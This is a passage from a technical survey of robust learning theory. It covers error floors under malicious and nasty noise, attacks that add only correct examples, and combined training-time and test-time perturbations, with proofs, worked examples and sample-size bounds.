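The first n − 1 coordinates of each input are +1 or −1 at random, and the label can be any fixed function of them. The last coordinate repeats the label in a faint form, for example as +0.01 or −0.01. An ordinary learner reads the sign of the last coordinate and is always right. The adversary can set this coordinate to zero with a tiny perturbation, and the learner then has to work out the label from the other coordinates. A perfectly robust classifier exists, since rounding the first n − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and applying the function gives the right label. But these coordinates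 have 2^(n−1) possible combinations, and when the function is chosen at random, knowing the labels of the combinations in the sample doesn't help the learner predict the labels of the rest.

With m examples, the expected robust loss of any learner, averaged over all the functions, is therefore at least 1/2 − m/2^n. With a million examples and 27 coordinates, this bound is above 49%. Prach and Lampert also prove an exponential upper bound on the number of examples needed. Suppose every coordinate of the input lies between 0 and 1, and some classifier withstands changes of up to γ per coordinate. Then about 37·(1/γ)^n examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, to reach 99% robust accuracy against changes of up to γ/2. With γ = 0.1 and 10 coordinates, this is 370 billion examples.

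This family of problems doesn't contradict the 2026 theorems, because the sample size they require depends on the VC dimension of the chosen class. To contain a perfectly robust classifier for every problem in the family, a class must be able to label the 2^(n−1) combinations of the other coordinates in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least 2^(n−1). Ordinary learning of such a class also takes exponentially many examples on its hardest distributions, and is easy here only because the last coordinate reveals the label. If we instead choose the linear classifiers, whose VC dimension is about n, the theorems guarantee that a moderate sample brings the learner close to R\*(r₂). But when n is large, no linear classifier closely matches a typical function of the other coordinates, so R\*(r₂) is near 1/2, and a learner can meet the guarantee while doing little better than guessing.

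## What does corrupted training data cost when test inputs are clean?

An adversary that can corrupt a fixed fraction η of the training data can keep the learner's error at about η, however many examples the learner collects. The number of examples needed to get close to this error still grows only linearly in d. In this section, "error" means ordinary error because the test inputs are clean, and the setting is realizable unless stated otherwise.

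### Malicious and nasty noise

In the malicious noise model, which Valiant described in 1985, each training example is clean with probability 1−η, and otherwise the adversary chooses both its input and its label. The adversary may know the distribution and the true classifier, and it may use earlier examples, but it can't choose which examples to replace.

Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the whole clean sample, then chooses about an η fraction of the examples to replace. It can therefore delete the examples most useful to the learner. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) uses "noise" only for corruption at random positions and "poisoning" when the adversary picks the examples, but the name "nasty noise" remains in use.

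### Two worlds that produce the same data

Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the rate of malicious noise is ε/(1+ε) or higher. Diochnos gives a short version of the proof, which needs only two inputs, u and v, and two classifiers in the class that agree on u and disagree on v. Suppose both label u positive, and v makes up a fraction ε of the inputs. A classifier that gets v wrong then has an error of at least ε.

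Whenever the adversary may interfere, it sends v with the wrong label. Take ε = 0.1, so that η = 0.1/1.1 = 1/11. On average, every 11 examples then include nine clean copies of u, one clean copy of v with its correct label, and one copy of v from the adversary with the wrong label, so the learner sees v equally often with each label.

| Example | Share if v is really positive | Share if v is really negative |
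|---|---|---|
| u, labelled positive | 9/11 | 9/11 |
| v, labelled positive | 1/11 (clean) | 1/11 (planted) |
| v, labelled negative | 1/11 (planted) | 1/11 (clean) |

The shares are the same in both worlds, so the learner can't tell from the data which world it is in. Whatever label it gives v will be wrong in one of them, and its error there will be 10%. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the learner's estimates of the three shares more precise.

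The same thing happens for any ε at which the clean and planted copies of v are equally common, which means (1−η)·ε = η. Solving for η gives the threshold noise rate, ε/(1+ε). An adversary with a higher rate can send clean examples the rest of the time. Solving for ε gives the minimum error at a given noise rate, η/(1−η). For example, a learner can't guarantee an error below 1% if the noise rate is about 0.99% or more.

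Kearns and Li called this technique the method of induced distributions. It also works for goals other than accuracy. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) uses it to prove that an adversary can force any learner to be excessively unfair, again regardless of the amount of data.

### Why random label errors leave no floor

Wrong labels alone don't create the floor. Suppose that each label flips independently with probability η, where η is below 1/2. A classifier whose true error is e disagrees with a noisy label either because it is wrong and the label is right, or because it is right and the label is wrong. As Diochnos shows, the total rate of disagreement is

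(1−η)·e + η·(1−e) = η + (1−2η)·e.

This rises with e, so the classifier that best fits the noisy data in the long run is also the best one on clean data. With 40% of the labels flipped, a perfect classifier disagrees with 40% of them and a classifier with 10% true error disagrees with 42%. A large enough sample can tell the two apart. For a finite class H, choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements gives an error below ε with probability at least 1−δ if

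m ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²·(1−2η)²).

At a noise rate of η = 40%, the factor 1/(1−2η)² is 25. With random label noise, the learner needs more samples as η approaches 1/2, but the noise doesn't limit the accuracy it can reach.

The floor also does not appear if an adversary decides, at randomly chosen positions, whether to flip the label. Diochnos shows that this is no harder for the same learner than having all of those labels flipped. The adversary needs more freedom to create a floor. Under malicious noise, it can change the input and so put all its false labels on v. Under nasty noise, it can look for the copies of v in the sample and alter those.

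### Reaching the floor with a moderate sample

With enough data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the floor by empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary version of RERM, which chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on the corrupted sample. Under malicious noise, the true classifier disagrees with the labels of at most about a fraction η of the m training examples, so the chosen classifier disagrees with no more than that. Even if all its disagreements are with clean examples, it gets at most about ηm of the roughly (1−η)m clean examples wrong, a fraction of η/(1−η). Because the clean examples are independent draws from the true distribution, the error on fresh inputs is at most slightly higher than this fraction when the number of clean examples is large compared with d.

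The same learner can do worse under nasty noise, because the adversary may have removed examples that the chosen classifier gets wrong. The classifier disagrees with at most a fraction η of the corrupted sample, but it may also be wrong on all of the removed examples, so its error on the original sample can be as high as 2η.

This bound, too, is the best possible for a classifier that gives every input a fixed label. Suppose v makes up a fraction 2η of the inputs and the adversary flips the label on half of its copies. In both worlds, v then appears equally often with positive and negative labels, so any fixed label for v is wrong in one of them, giving an error of 2η. At η = 0.1 the lower bound on worst-case error is 20%, compared with 11.1% under malicious noise. It is higher because each flip adds a false label for v and removes a true one, whereas the malicious adversary mostly replaces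 copies of u.

An adversary who can only delete training examples does less damage. The remaining labels are all correct, so any classifier that fits them all is wrong on at most the deleted fraction η of the original sample. Deletion is far more harmful when test inputs are also attacked. *Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning* recounts that if the adversary can choose its corruption to cause an error on one particular test input, the error in the realizable setting grows to order dη, where d is the VC dimension. When the adversary doesn't know the test input, d affects only the number of examples needed.

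### Is nasty noise harder to handle than malicious noise?

With unlimited computing time, a learner can achieve an error of order η under both kinds of noise, for every class of finite VC dimension, by searching the whole class for the classifier that disagrees least with the training data. But this search is usually too slow, and fast learners tolerate much less noise. Kearns and Li showed how to convert any fast learner for clean data into one that withstands malicious noise. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the converted learner withstands a noise rate of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the original learner needs. This is about 0.1% for s = 10,000. Later algorithms for linear classifiers withstand higher rates, but only on restricted families of distributions, such as the uniform distribution.

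It was therefore unclear whether a fast learner for malicious noise could be turned into one for nasty noise. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution.

If it does, the two are essentially equivalent. Given a fast learner with error τ under malicious noise at rate η, there is a fast learner for nasty noise at the same rate with an error of about

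τ·(1−η) + η.

One way to read the formula is that the new learner may be wrong on the whole fraction η that the adversary removed and has its old error τ on the rest. With τ = η/(1−η), the best value for fixed labels, the total is exactly 2η.

For a learner designed for one known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues prove that for any number r, there is a class that a fast algorithm can learn accurately under the uniform distribution with malicious noise at some rate η, while no fast algorithm reaches 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

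The learner for malicious noise exploits contradictions in the data. If the same input appears with both labels, the adversary must have planted at least one of the copies, which partly reveals where it corrupted the data. A nasty adversary can avoid leaving a contradiction by replacing the true copy. Many algorithms ignore contradictions, in that adding an input twice, once with each label, doesn't change their output. Blanc and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it also tolerates nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c < 1/2. Under the same cryptographic assumption, they also show that c can't be raised above 1/2.

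Nasty noise also undermines a standard way of making a learner more reliable. With clean data, one can train several classifiers on separate batches and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. An adversary who sees the whole sample can coordinate its changes to the batches and the held-out examples, so held-out accuracy is no longer a reliable guide to which classifier is best. Blanc and colleagues found a more delicate procedure that still raises the probability of success to 1−δ with a number of examples that grows only with log(1/δ), as in ordinary learning. The procedure adds a small amount of error, which the learner can reduce with more data.

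### Randomised classifiers halve some of the floors

An input like v, which appears equally often with both labels, is the worst case for a classifier with fixed labels. If the classifier instead labels v by a fair coin toss each time, it is wrong on v half the time in both worlds. In the example with ε = 0.1, its expected error is 5% in each world, rather than 10% in one and 0% in the other.

In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no randomised classifier can guarantee an error below half the malicious floor, but with a number of examples linear in d they could only achieve 6/7 of the floor. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) closed this gap and determined the best possible error for several kinds of noise. The last two columns of the table give the values at η = 10%.

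| Type of corruption | Best error, fixed labels | Best error, randomised | Fixed, η = 10% | Randomised, η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1−η) | η/(2(1−η)) | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty, any distribution | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% | 15% |
| Nasty, known distribution | 2η | η | 20% | 10% |
| Labels only, adversary picks which | 2η | η | 20% | 10% |

The last row also covers agnostic noise, where the adversary replaces the true classifier with another labelling rule that differs from it on at most a fraction η of the inputs. The errors in the table are measured against the true classifier. If we measure error against the corrupted labels instead, as is common in agnostic learning, empirical risk minimisation achieves error of about η without randomisation.

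The value 3η/2 surprised researchers, because earlier work had left open anything between η and 2η. Under malicious noise, the optimal error for a randomised learner is half of η/(1−η). The conversion formula of Blanc and colleagues multiplies this error by 1−η and adds η, which gives 3η/2. Blanc proves that no learner can guarantee a lower error for all distributions, even with unlimited data. If the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, the lowest error it can guarantee falls to η. A somewhat larger sample of unlabelled inputs can replace a full description of the distribution, provided that the adversary hasn't tampered with it.

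To reach the optimum under malicious noise, the learner has to account for not knowing which examples are clean. Blanc therefore looks for a randomised classifier that has a small error on every possible explanation of the data. An explanation consists of a classifier in the class and a set of (1−η)m examples that it labels perfectly, with the remaining examples attributed to the adversary. The true classifier and the clean examples form one such explanation, so such a randomised classifier also has a small error on the clean data.

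A minimax argument shows that a suitable classifier exists, and that it can be a random mixture of majority votes, each among at most seven members of the class. The votes are necessary because for some classes, even of VC dimension 1, a random mixture of single members can't achieve any of the optimal values in the table. As with robustness at test time, the learner has to go outside the class, but here only to beat the error that fixed labels allow.

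Getting close to the error floor takes a moderate number of examples. For malicious noise, the learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the floor, where d is the VC dimension, and the same learner achieves an error of 3η/2 under nasty noise. If the distribution is known, getting within ε of the floor of η also takes about d/ε² examples. For corrupted labels, the bound is d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For example, coming within 1 percentage point of the malicious-noise floor takes 100,000 examples when d = 10 and 200,000 when d = 20, ignoring constants. At η = 10%, the error is about 6.6% in both cases, and a hundred times as much data would reduce it only to about 5.7%.

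Randomisation matters less when no single input is common. Blanc shows that the learner can then make its random choices once, in advance, and fix every input's label with almost no loss. The higher floors in the "fixed labels" column therefore come from inputs like v that carry a large share of the probability. A practical system could often memorise the right label for such an input if it had a trustworthy source for it.

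### An adversary who adds only correct examples

The mildest adversary can only add correctly labeled examples to the training data. It chooses them after seeing the m clean examples and can add as many as it likes. The learner then receives the whole collection in random order. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) introduced this model in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*. They call the adversary monotone, a term used in the study of algorithms for changes that ought to make a problem easier. Data curation can work the same way, for instance when an engineer looks at a data set and adds examples of a rare category.

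In this case, the error can still go to zero as the number of clean examples, m, grows. A classifier that fits all the examples also fits the m clean ones, which are still independent draws from the true distribution. Empirical risk minimisation therefore still has an expected error of order (d/m)·log(m/d), no matter how many examples the adversary adds. The best learners for clean data achieve d/m, without the logarithmic factor, but Larsen and colleagues show that all the known ones no longer achieve that rate when the adversary adds examples.

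Majority votes lose it because the additions can make the voting classifiers err on the same inputs. The simplest version of the proof uses a little over m/log m possible inputs, all equally likely. The true classifier labels everything negative, and every other classifier in the class labels exactly one of these inputs positive. Each input also has a marker, an extra point that never occurs among the test inputs and that every classifier labels negative.

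With probability at least 1/2, some input x is missing from the clean sample. The adversary adds a few copies of the marker for x, correctly labelled negative. Suppose the training procedure breaks ties by returning the classifier that is positive at x whenever its data contains the marker for x but not x itself. That classifier fits all the data, so the procedure is still a valid form of empirical risk minimisation. Most subsamples contain a copy of the marker, so most voters are wrong at x, and so is the vote. The vote's error is of order (log m)/m instead of 1/m.

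If each voter trains on a constant fraction of the data, a constant number of additions is enough, about six for a vote among three classifiers trained on separate thirds of the sample. The tie-breaking rule is artificial, but Larsen and colleagues get the same result, with a slightly larger class, for a procedure that picks at random among all the classifiers that fit the data. When the test radius is zero, Montasser's bagging method is a vote of this kind, so correct additions can make it worse by a logarithmic factor too.

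The one-inclusion graph algorithm does much worse. To label a test input, it lists every way the class can label the training inputs and the test input together, and links any two labellings that differ at a single point. It then directs each link so that no labelling has too many links pointing away from it. If two labellings fit the training labels and differ only on the test input, the algorithm picks the one their link points to. With clean data its expected error is at most d/(m+1), because the test input is interchangeable with the training inputs. An adversary that doubles the sample with correctly labelled points can raise this error to 1/4, even for a class of VC dimension 1. The bound d/(m+1) still holds if the adversary has to choose its additions before it sees the clean sample, so the damage comes from the way the additions depend on the clean examples.

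These results left open whether another learner could keep the rate d/m. In August 2026 Mehrotra proved that no learner can in general. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) reports that the optimal worst-case rate for d ≥ 2 is of order (d/m)·log(m/d) once m is large compared with d, even for randomised and improper learners. With d = 10 and m = 10,000, the logarithmic factor is about 7. For d = 1, the rate stays at 1/m.

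Mehrotra's proof is another two-worlds argument. For certain pairs of possible true classifiers, the adversary can add correct examples until the data set looks the same under both. The two classifiers disagree on a point that has probability of only about (log m)/m, so the unavoidable error shrinks as the sample grows, unlike under malicious noise.

The extra factor doesn't apply to every class. Johny proves that correctly labeled additions are harmless whenever the class is intersection-closed, meaning that the intersection of two classifiers' positive regions is also the positive region of a classifier in the class. For example, suppose the class is rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and the learner outputs the smallest one that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the gap between them. Adding a positive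 example either enlarges the learner's rectangle or leaves it unchanged, and adding a negative example has no effect. So whatever the original sample, the additions can't increase the learner's error.

For intersection-closed classes, Johny obtains an expected error of at most (21d + 34)/m, which is 118/m for rectangles in the plane. Intervals on a line are intersection-closed and have VC dimension 2, but Mehrotra proved that for another class of VC dimension 2, every learner's error includes the extra logarithmic factor. The VC dimension alone therefore doesn't determine whether correct additions slow learning down. Linear classifiers are not intersection-closed, and whether they can be learned without the extra factor is an open question.

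## If both perturbations are small, what does the combination cost?

Suppose the adversary can move every training input by at most r₁ and every test input by at most r₂, but can't change any labels. If the two classes lie far enough apart, this adversary leaves no error floor, unlike one who can replace a fraction η of the training data. In the distribution-free worst case, the learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than in ordinary learning. But it loses margin, because its robust loss comes close to R\*(2r₁ + r₂), the best possible at a larger radius, instead of R\*(r₂).

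### Training at a larger radius

Awasthi and colleagues first consider a learner that has unlimited data and so knows the corrupted distribution P̃ exactly. If the learner runs RERM on P̃ at radius r₁ + r₂, its output ĥ has a robust loss of at most R\*(2r₁ + r₂) when the adversary moves clean test inputs by up to r₂.

To prove this, write L(P, h, r) for the robust loss of a classifier h at radius r on a distribution P. Let h₀ be the classifier in the class with the smallest robust loss on the clean distribution P\* at radius 2r₁ + r₂. Three inequalities link ĥ to h₀:

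1. L(P\*, ĥ, r₂) ≤ L(P̃, ĥ, r₁ + r₂). The adversary moved each clean input x to some x̃ at most r₁ away and kept its label. If a point z within r₂ of x fools ĥ, then z lies within r₁ + r₂ of x̃, so ĥ also makes a robust error at x̃ at the larger radius.
2. L(P̃, ĥ, r₁ + r₂) ≤ L(P̃, h₀, r₁ + r₂). RERM returns the classifier with the smallest robust loss on P̃ at this radius, so h₀ can't do better than ĥ there.
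3. L(P̃, h₀, r₁ + r₂) ≤ L(P\*, h₀, 2r₁ + r₂). If a point within r₁ + r₂ of x̃ fools h₀, that point lies within 2r₁ + r₂ of x, so h₀ also makes a robust error at x at the larger radius.

The last quantity equals R\*(2r₁ + r₂) by the choice of h₀, which completes the proof. The training radius counts twice because the clean inputs may lie r₁ away from the ones the learner trained on, and because the corrupted data may make a good classifier look worse than it is. The learner has to know r₁ + r₂, but not the two radii separately.

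If the radii are equal, the guarantee is R\* at three times the test radius. In the earlier example, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a true threshold at 0.5, R\*(r) is 2r for small r. When both radii are 0.05, the bound is R\*(0.15) = 0.3, compared with a benchmark of R\*(0.05) = 0.1. The actual loss can be lower than the bound. If the adversary moves every training input 0.05 to the right, the labels change at 0.55, and all thresholds from 0.45 to 0.65 have the same robust loss on the training data at radius 0.1. RERM may return any of them, and the worst, 0.65, has a robust loss of 0.2 at test time.

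The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for any loss and any distance between distributions, as long as the same distance measures both attacks. Awasthi and colleagues also extend it to methods that only come within a factor α of the smallest robust loss on P̃, for which the bound becomes α·R\*(2r₁ + r₂). This is useful because adversarial training only approximates RERM. They don't expect the converse, that robustness against training-time attacks implies robustness at test time.

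### The number of examples

With a finite sample, RERM can fail even on clean data, but a majority vote can replace it. The resulting bound follows from two published results, though neither paper states it. It assumes that the perturbed training examples are drawn independently from P̃.

Suppose first that R\*(2r₁ + r₂) = 0. By the third inequality, the smallest robust loss on P̃ at radius r₁ + r₂ is then also zero, so the learner faces a realizable problem at that radius. The theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri holds for every distribution, including P̃, and for all perturbation sets, including balls of radius r₁ + r₂. Their learner, binomial bagging, therefore needs only about

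m ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

perturbed examples, up to a constant factor, to reach a robust loss of at most ε on P̃ at radius r₁ + r₂, with probability at least 1−δ. By the first inequality, the same classifier has a robust loss of at most ε on P\* at radius r₂. That inequality holds for any function from inputs to labels, so it doesn't matter that the vote may lie outside the class.

For d = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 1,300 examples, leaving out the constant. This is the same number as in ordinary learning. The two radii only determine whether the assumption R\*(2r₁ + r₂) = 0 holds and don't appear in the formula. No learner can improve on this rate for all problems, because in some of them the inputs lie so far apart that the adversary can't turn one into another.

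The agnostic version works in the same way. Write R′ for R\*(2r₁ + r₂) and k for d + log(1/δ). The best robust loss on P̃ at radius r₁ + r₂ is at most R′, and the bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri increases with this loss, so we can substitute R′ for it. The learner's robust loss on clean inputs at radius r₂ is then at most

R′ + C·(√(R′·k/m) + k/m),

where C is a constant. More data shrinks the second and third terms but leaves R′ as it is. A learner with a large sample may therefore still do much worse than R\*(r₂), if the robust loss of the best classifier rises steeply between the two radii.

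If the same argument had used the 2019 bound for test-time attacks, learning under both attacks would have seemed to require exponentially more data than ordinary learning for some classes.

Researchers had already studied tolerant guarantees, which compare a learner's error at one radius with that of the best classifier at a larger radius. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) is a recent example. With clean data, using the larger radius weakens the guarantee to make learning easier. Montasser reports that the best earlier bound for tolerant learning grew with the input dimension n, and that bagging removes both this dependence and the need for tolerance.

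A tolerant learner can also handle perturbed training data, but it needs an even larger margin. Suppose r₁ = r₂ = 0.1, and we judge the learner at radius 0.2 on P̃ against the best classifier at radius 0.3. Translated back to the clean distribution, its guarantee is relative to R\*(0.4), whereas binomial bagging competes with R\*(0.3).

### When the adversary sees the whole sample

The perturbed examples are independent if the adversary decides in advance how to move each possible input, perhaps with some randomness, and doesn't look at the rest of the sample. An adversary that sees all m clean examples can coordinate the moves, and may move one example to the left because another is missing. The perturbed examples then depend on one another, and the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri no longer applies.

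Their proof fails at the step from a fixed sample to a new test input. For any fixed sample that some classifier in the class fits robustly, even one that an adversary has perturbed, leaving out each example in turn produces at most 60d failures. Applying this limit to a new test input requires that any of the m + 1 examples could have been the test input. But an adversary that reacts to the m remaining examples may move them differently depending on which one we set aside. We then have m + 1 different perturbed samples, and the limit applies to none of the comparisons we need.

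This kind of dependence can do real damage even when every example is correct, as Larsen and colleagues found with their monotone adversary. They also point out a difficulty for proofs that reconstruct a classifier from a small part of the sample. Once we fix that part, the remaining examples are no longer independent draws. Their adversary adds points rather than moving them, so their lower bounds don't directly apply to small perturbations.

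For some classes, a simpler argument still works. Suppose RERM at radius r₁ + r₂ outputs a classifier that makes no robust errors on the perturbed sample. Applying the first inequality to each example shows that this classifier also makes no robust errors at radius r₂ on the original clean sample, which the learner never sees. The clean examples are still independent, whatever the adversary did afterwards. If robust errors converge uniformly over the class and the sample is large, the classifier therefore has a small robust loss on the whole distribution.

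Thresholds on a line meet this condition, because they can produce at most m + 1 patterns of robust errors on m examples. The class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails doesn't meet it. For such classes, these results don't determine how many examples a learner needs against a coordinated adversary.

Chao and Dobriban make the same distinction in statistical estimation, between independent and coordinated shifts of the observations. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) bounds the sample size needed to estimate a distribution against an adversary who knows the true distribution and the learning algorithm, and who may move up to s training examples by a bounded amount. The required sample size grows by a factor with one term proportional to s and another proportional to s². It depends at most logarithmically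 on how far each example may move. This model has no test-time attack.

### Two attacks that are harmless alone

In some problems, either attack alone does no harm, but the two together defeat every classifier. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with all negative inputs at the point c − γ on a line and all positive inputs at c + γ. The learner knows that γ = 0.15 but doesn't know c. Both attacks have radius 0.1.

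If only the test inputs can move, the learner sees the two points exactly and puts a threshold at c. The adversary can't push any input across it, because every input is 0.15 away. If only the training inputs can move, the learner can put its threshold halfway between the largest negative and the smallest positive training input. Each of these is at most 0.1 from its original position, so the threshold is at most 0.1 from c and still separates the clean test inputs.

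With both attacks, the learner can't distinguish the world where c = 0.1 from the world where c = −0.1.

| | c = 0.1 | c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean negative and positive inputs | −0.05 and 0.25 | −0.25 and 0.05 |
| Adversary's move on the training data | 0.1 to the left | 0.1 to the right |
| Training data | −0.15 and 0.15 | −0.15 and 0.15 |
| Range of negative test inputs after the attack | −0.15 to 0.05 | −0.35 to −0.15 |
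| Range of positive test inputs after the attack | 0.15 to 0.35 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Answer needed at 0 | Negative | Positive |

The training data are the same in both worlds, but a robust classifier must label 0 negative in one and positive in the other. Whichever label the learner's classifier gives 0, it is wrong in one of the worlds, and there the adversary can make the classifier misclassify half of the test inputs by moving them to 0. Its robust loss in that world is at least 1/2, even though R\*(0.1) = 0 in both. A learner that chooses the label at random still chooses the wrong one with probability at least 1/2 in one of the worlds, so it can't reach the success probability of 2/3 that the definition requires. More data doesn't help, because every further example repeats one of the same two points.

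Awasthi and colleagues' bound is exact here. At radius 2r₁ + r₂ = 0.3, the adversary can move both classes to the same point, so R\*(0.3) = 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves.

The same construction works whenever γ is at most r₁ + r₂. The two worlds are c = ±r₁, or c = ±γ if γ is smaller than r₁. In either case, the adversary can make the training data identical in both worlds, then move a negative input to 0 in one and a positive input to 0 in the other. The learner therefore needs γ to be greater than r₁ + r₂. It still fails at equality because both inputs can just reach 0.

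Having γ > r₁ + r₂ is also sufficient for zero robust loss, as long as the learner has seen both classes, which happens with probability above 99% after eight examples. The learner again uses the halfway threshold, which is the maximum-margin rule on a line and lies within r₁ of c. At test time, the adversary can move positive inputs no lower than c + γ − r₂ and negative inputs no higher than c − γ + r₂. Because γ exceeds r₁ + r₂, the threshold lies strictly between these two points, so the learner makes no errors. The argument doesn't require the perturbations to be independent, so it also covers an adversary who sees the whole sample.

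In this example, the margins that the two attacks require add up. The learner needs γ above 0.1 against either attack alone and above 0.2 against both. The general guarantee for RERM reaches zero only when γ is above 2r₁ + r₂ = 0.3. For γ between 0.2 and 0.3, the maximum-margin rule succeeds, but RERM at radius r₁ + r₂ can fail.

For example, RERM can fail when γ = 0.25 and c = 0, which puts the clean inputs at −0.25 and 0.25. The adversary moves the training inputs towards each other, to −0.15 and 0.15. The perturbation sets of the two classes then overlap at radius 0.2, so every classifier makes robust errors on at least half of the training distribution. A threshold at 0 makes robust errors on all of it, although it would have no robust loss at test time. A constant classifier errs on only half, so RERM may return it, and its robust loss at test time is 1/2. Other minimisers, such as a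 threshold at 0.06, would have no robust loss at test time, so the outcome depends on how RERM breaks ties. The maximum-margin rule avoids the problem by using the largest radius at which it can still classify all the training data robustly, instead of a fixed radius.

The extra r₁ in the general guarantee therefore comes from the method, not from the double attack. With unlimited data, a nearest-neighbour rule also needs only the smaller margin, in any number of dimensions. Suppose every clean positive input is more than 2(r₁ + r₂) away from every clean negative one. After both attacks, a test input lies within r₁ + r₂ of a training input with the correct label and farther than r₁ + r₂ from every training input with the wrong label, so the nearest training input always has the correct label. But in high dimensions this rule can need exponentially many training examples. RERM and bagging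 need a wider margin, but for classes of moderate VC dimension bagging needs far fewer examples.

### Strong and weak benchmarks

Whether the learner in the γ = 0.15 example succeeds depends on the benchmark. The strong oracle of Awasthi and colleagues is given c, so its robust loss is zero in both worlds, and no learner can come within a constant factor of that. The weak oracle must use one classifier for every c that fits the training data, and its worst-case loss is 1/2. A learner that always predicts "positive" matches this loss, so it satisfies the weak definition while getting half of the test inputs wrong.

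The weak benchmark also depends on what we assume about the clean distribution. Suppose again that the training data lie at −0.15 and 0.15. If we assume that γ = 0.25, the clean inputs must have been at −0.25 and 0.25, since the training perturbation couldn't have moved any other pair 0.5 apart to these positions. The weak oracle then puts its threshold at 0 and has no loss. If we assume nothing about γ, the clean inputs might have been as close together as −0.05 and 0.05, and the weak oracle's loss is 1/2 again. The strong benchmark depends only on the clean distribution that generated the data, so these assumptions don't change it.

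The strong definition implies the weak one, with the same α, because the weak oracle's worst-case loss is at least as large as the strong oracle's loss in any possible world. Conversely, Awasthi and colleagues prove that a weak learner competes with the strong oracle at the larger radius 2r₁ + r₂, the same as in the guarantee for RERM. Any test distribution the weak oracle covers is within r₂ of some possible clean distribution, which is within r₁ of P̃, which is within r₁ of the true distribution. The weak oracle also covers the true distribution's own test shifts. The learner's robust loss at radius r₂ is therefore at most (1+α)·R\*(2r₁ + r₂) + ε.

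Awasthi and colleagues consider the weak definition less natural. It also makes efficient algorithms harder to design, because the learner must account for every clean distribution that could underlie the data.

The strong benchmark is less of a problem when total variation distance measures both attacks. If the adversary may replace 5% of the test distribution, it can make any classifier wrong on that 5%, so the benchmark is never zero. Awasthi and colleagues show that ordinary empirical risk minimisation is then competitive. If both shifts are 5%, for example, its loss is at most four times the benchmark. This guarantee is weak when the benchmark is large, and it relies on a loss that can't exceed 1. With squared error, a small fraction of extreme test points could make every predictor's loss infinite.

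### Other combinations of training and test corruption

Recent sample bounds that cover both stages mostly concern different kinds of corruption. The closest is in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025), where the adversary sees the training sample and replaces a fraction η of it with arbitrary points. The test distribution may also differ from the clean one by a bounded Wasserstein-1 distance. This limits how far inputs move on average, so a few test inputs may move a long way if the others hardly move.

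Li and colleagues consider linear predictors with a convex loss whose slope is bounded, and assume the clean data have bounded covariance. With about n/η examples, up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm comes within order √η of the smallest worst-case loss. For n = 100 and η = 1%, this means about 10,000 examples and an excess loss of order 0.1, ignoring constants and factors for the problem's scale. The guarantee concerns the convex loss rather than the fraction of inputs the adversary can make the predictor misclassify, so it isn't directly comparable with (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

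Li and colleagues also explain why enlarging the test radius doesn't suit this kind of corruption. Several earlier approaches put a larger set of possible test distributions around the contaminated data, intended to contain the clean distribution. Li and colleagues say the resulting guarantees can worsen with the input dimension and may not reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no test shift. This difficulty doesn't arise when every input moves slightly, because the training and test perturbations are then of the same kind and the triangle inequality bounds their combined size by their sum. For outliers, Li and colleagues instead treat the stages separately. They convert the test shift into a penalty on the size of the predictor's weights and use robust estimates of averages to limit the effect of the outliers.

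In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) study an adversary that corrupts the training data in both ways, replacing a fraction of the sample arbitrarily and moving the other examples by a small amount on average. They estimate the clean distribution from the corrupted data and apply the estimate to optimisation under distribution shift.

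The earlier *Principled learning method for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization with local perturbations* (2020) bounds the excess worst-case loss when the training data have moved slightly. But it assumes a smooth loss and requires both the perturbation of the training data and the radius of the test shift to shrink to zero as the sample grows. The derivation from Awasthi and colleagues and from Hanneke and Shaeiri allows both radii to stay fixed, but it requires the larger benchmark radius.

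Inputs can also change in both training and testing without anyone trying to cause errors. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies people who change their own features to get a favourable prediction, as a loan applicant might. In one of its settings, the learner sees only features that people have already changed. The paper shows that essentially every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under such behaviour. These people want a positive label whether or not it is correct, so their changes are more predictable than those of an adversary who can push inputs of either class in any direction.

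## Can one efficient algorithm withstand both attacks?

A polynomial-time algorithm can withstand both attacks on a linear classifier if a wide margin separates the two classes. Without such a margin, Awasthi and colleagues still come within a constant factor of the best robust loss, assuming the clean inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the training perturbation is small compared with the test perturbation.

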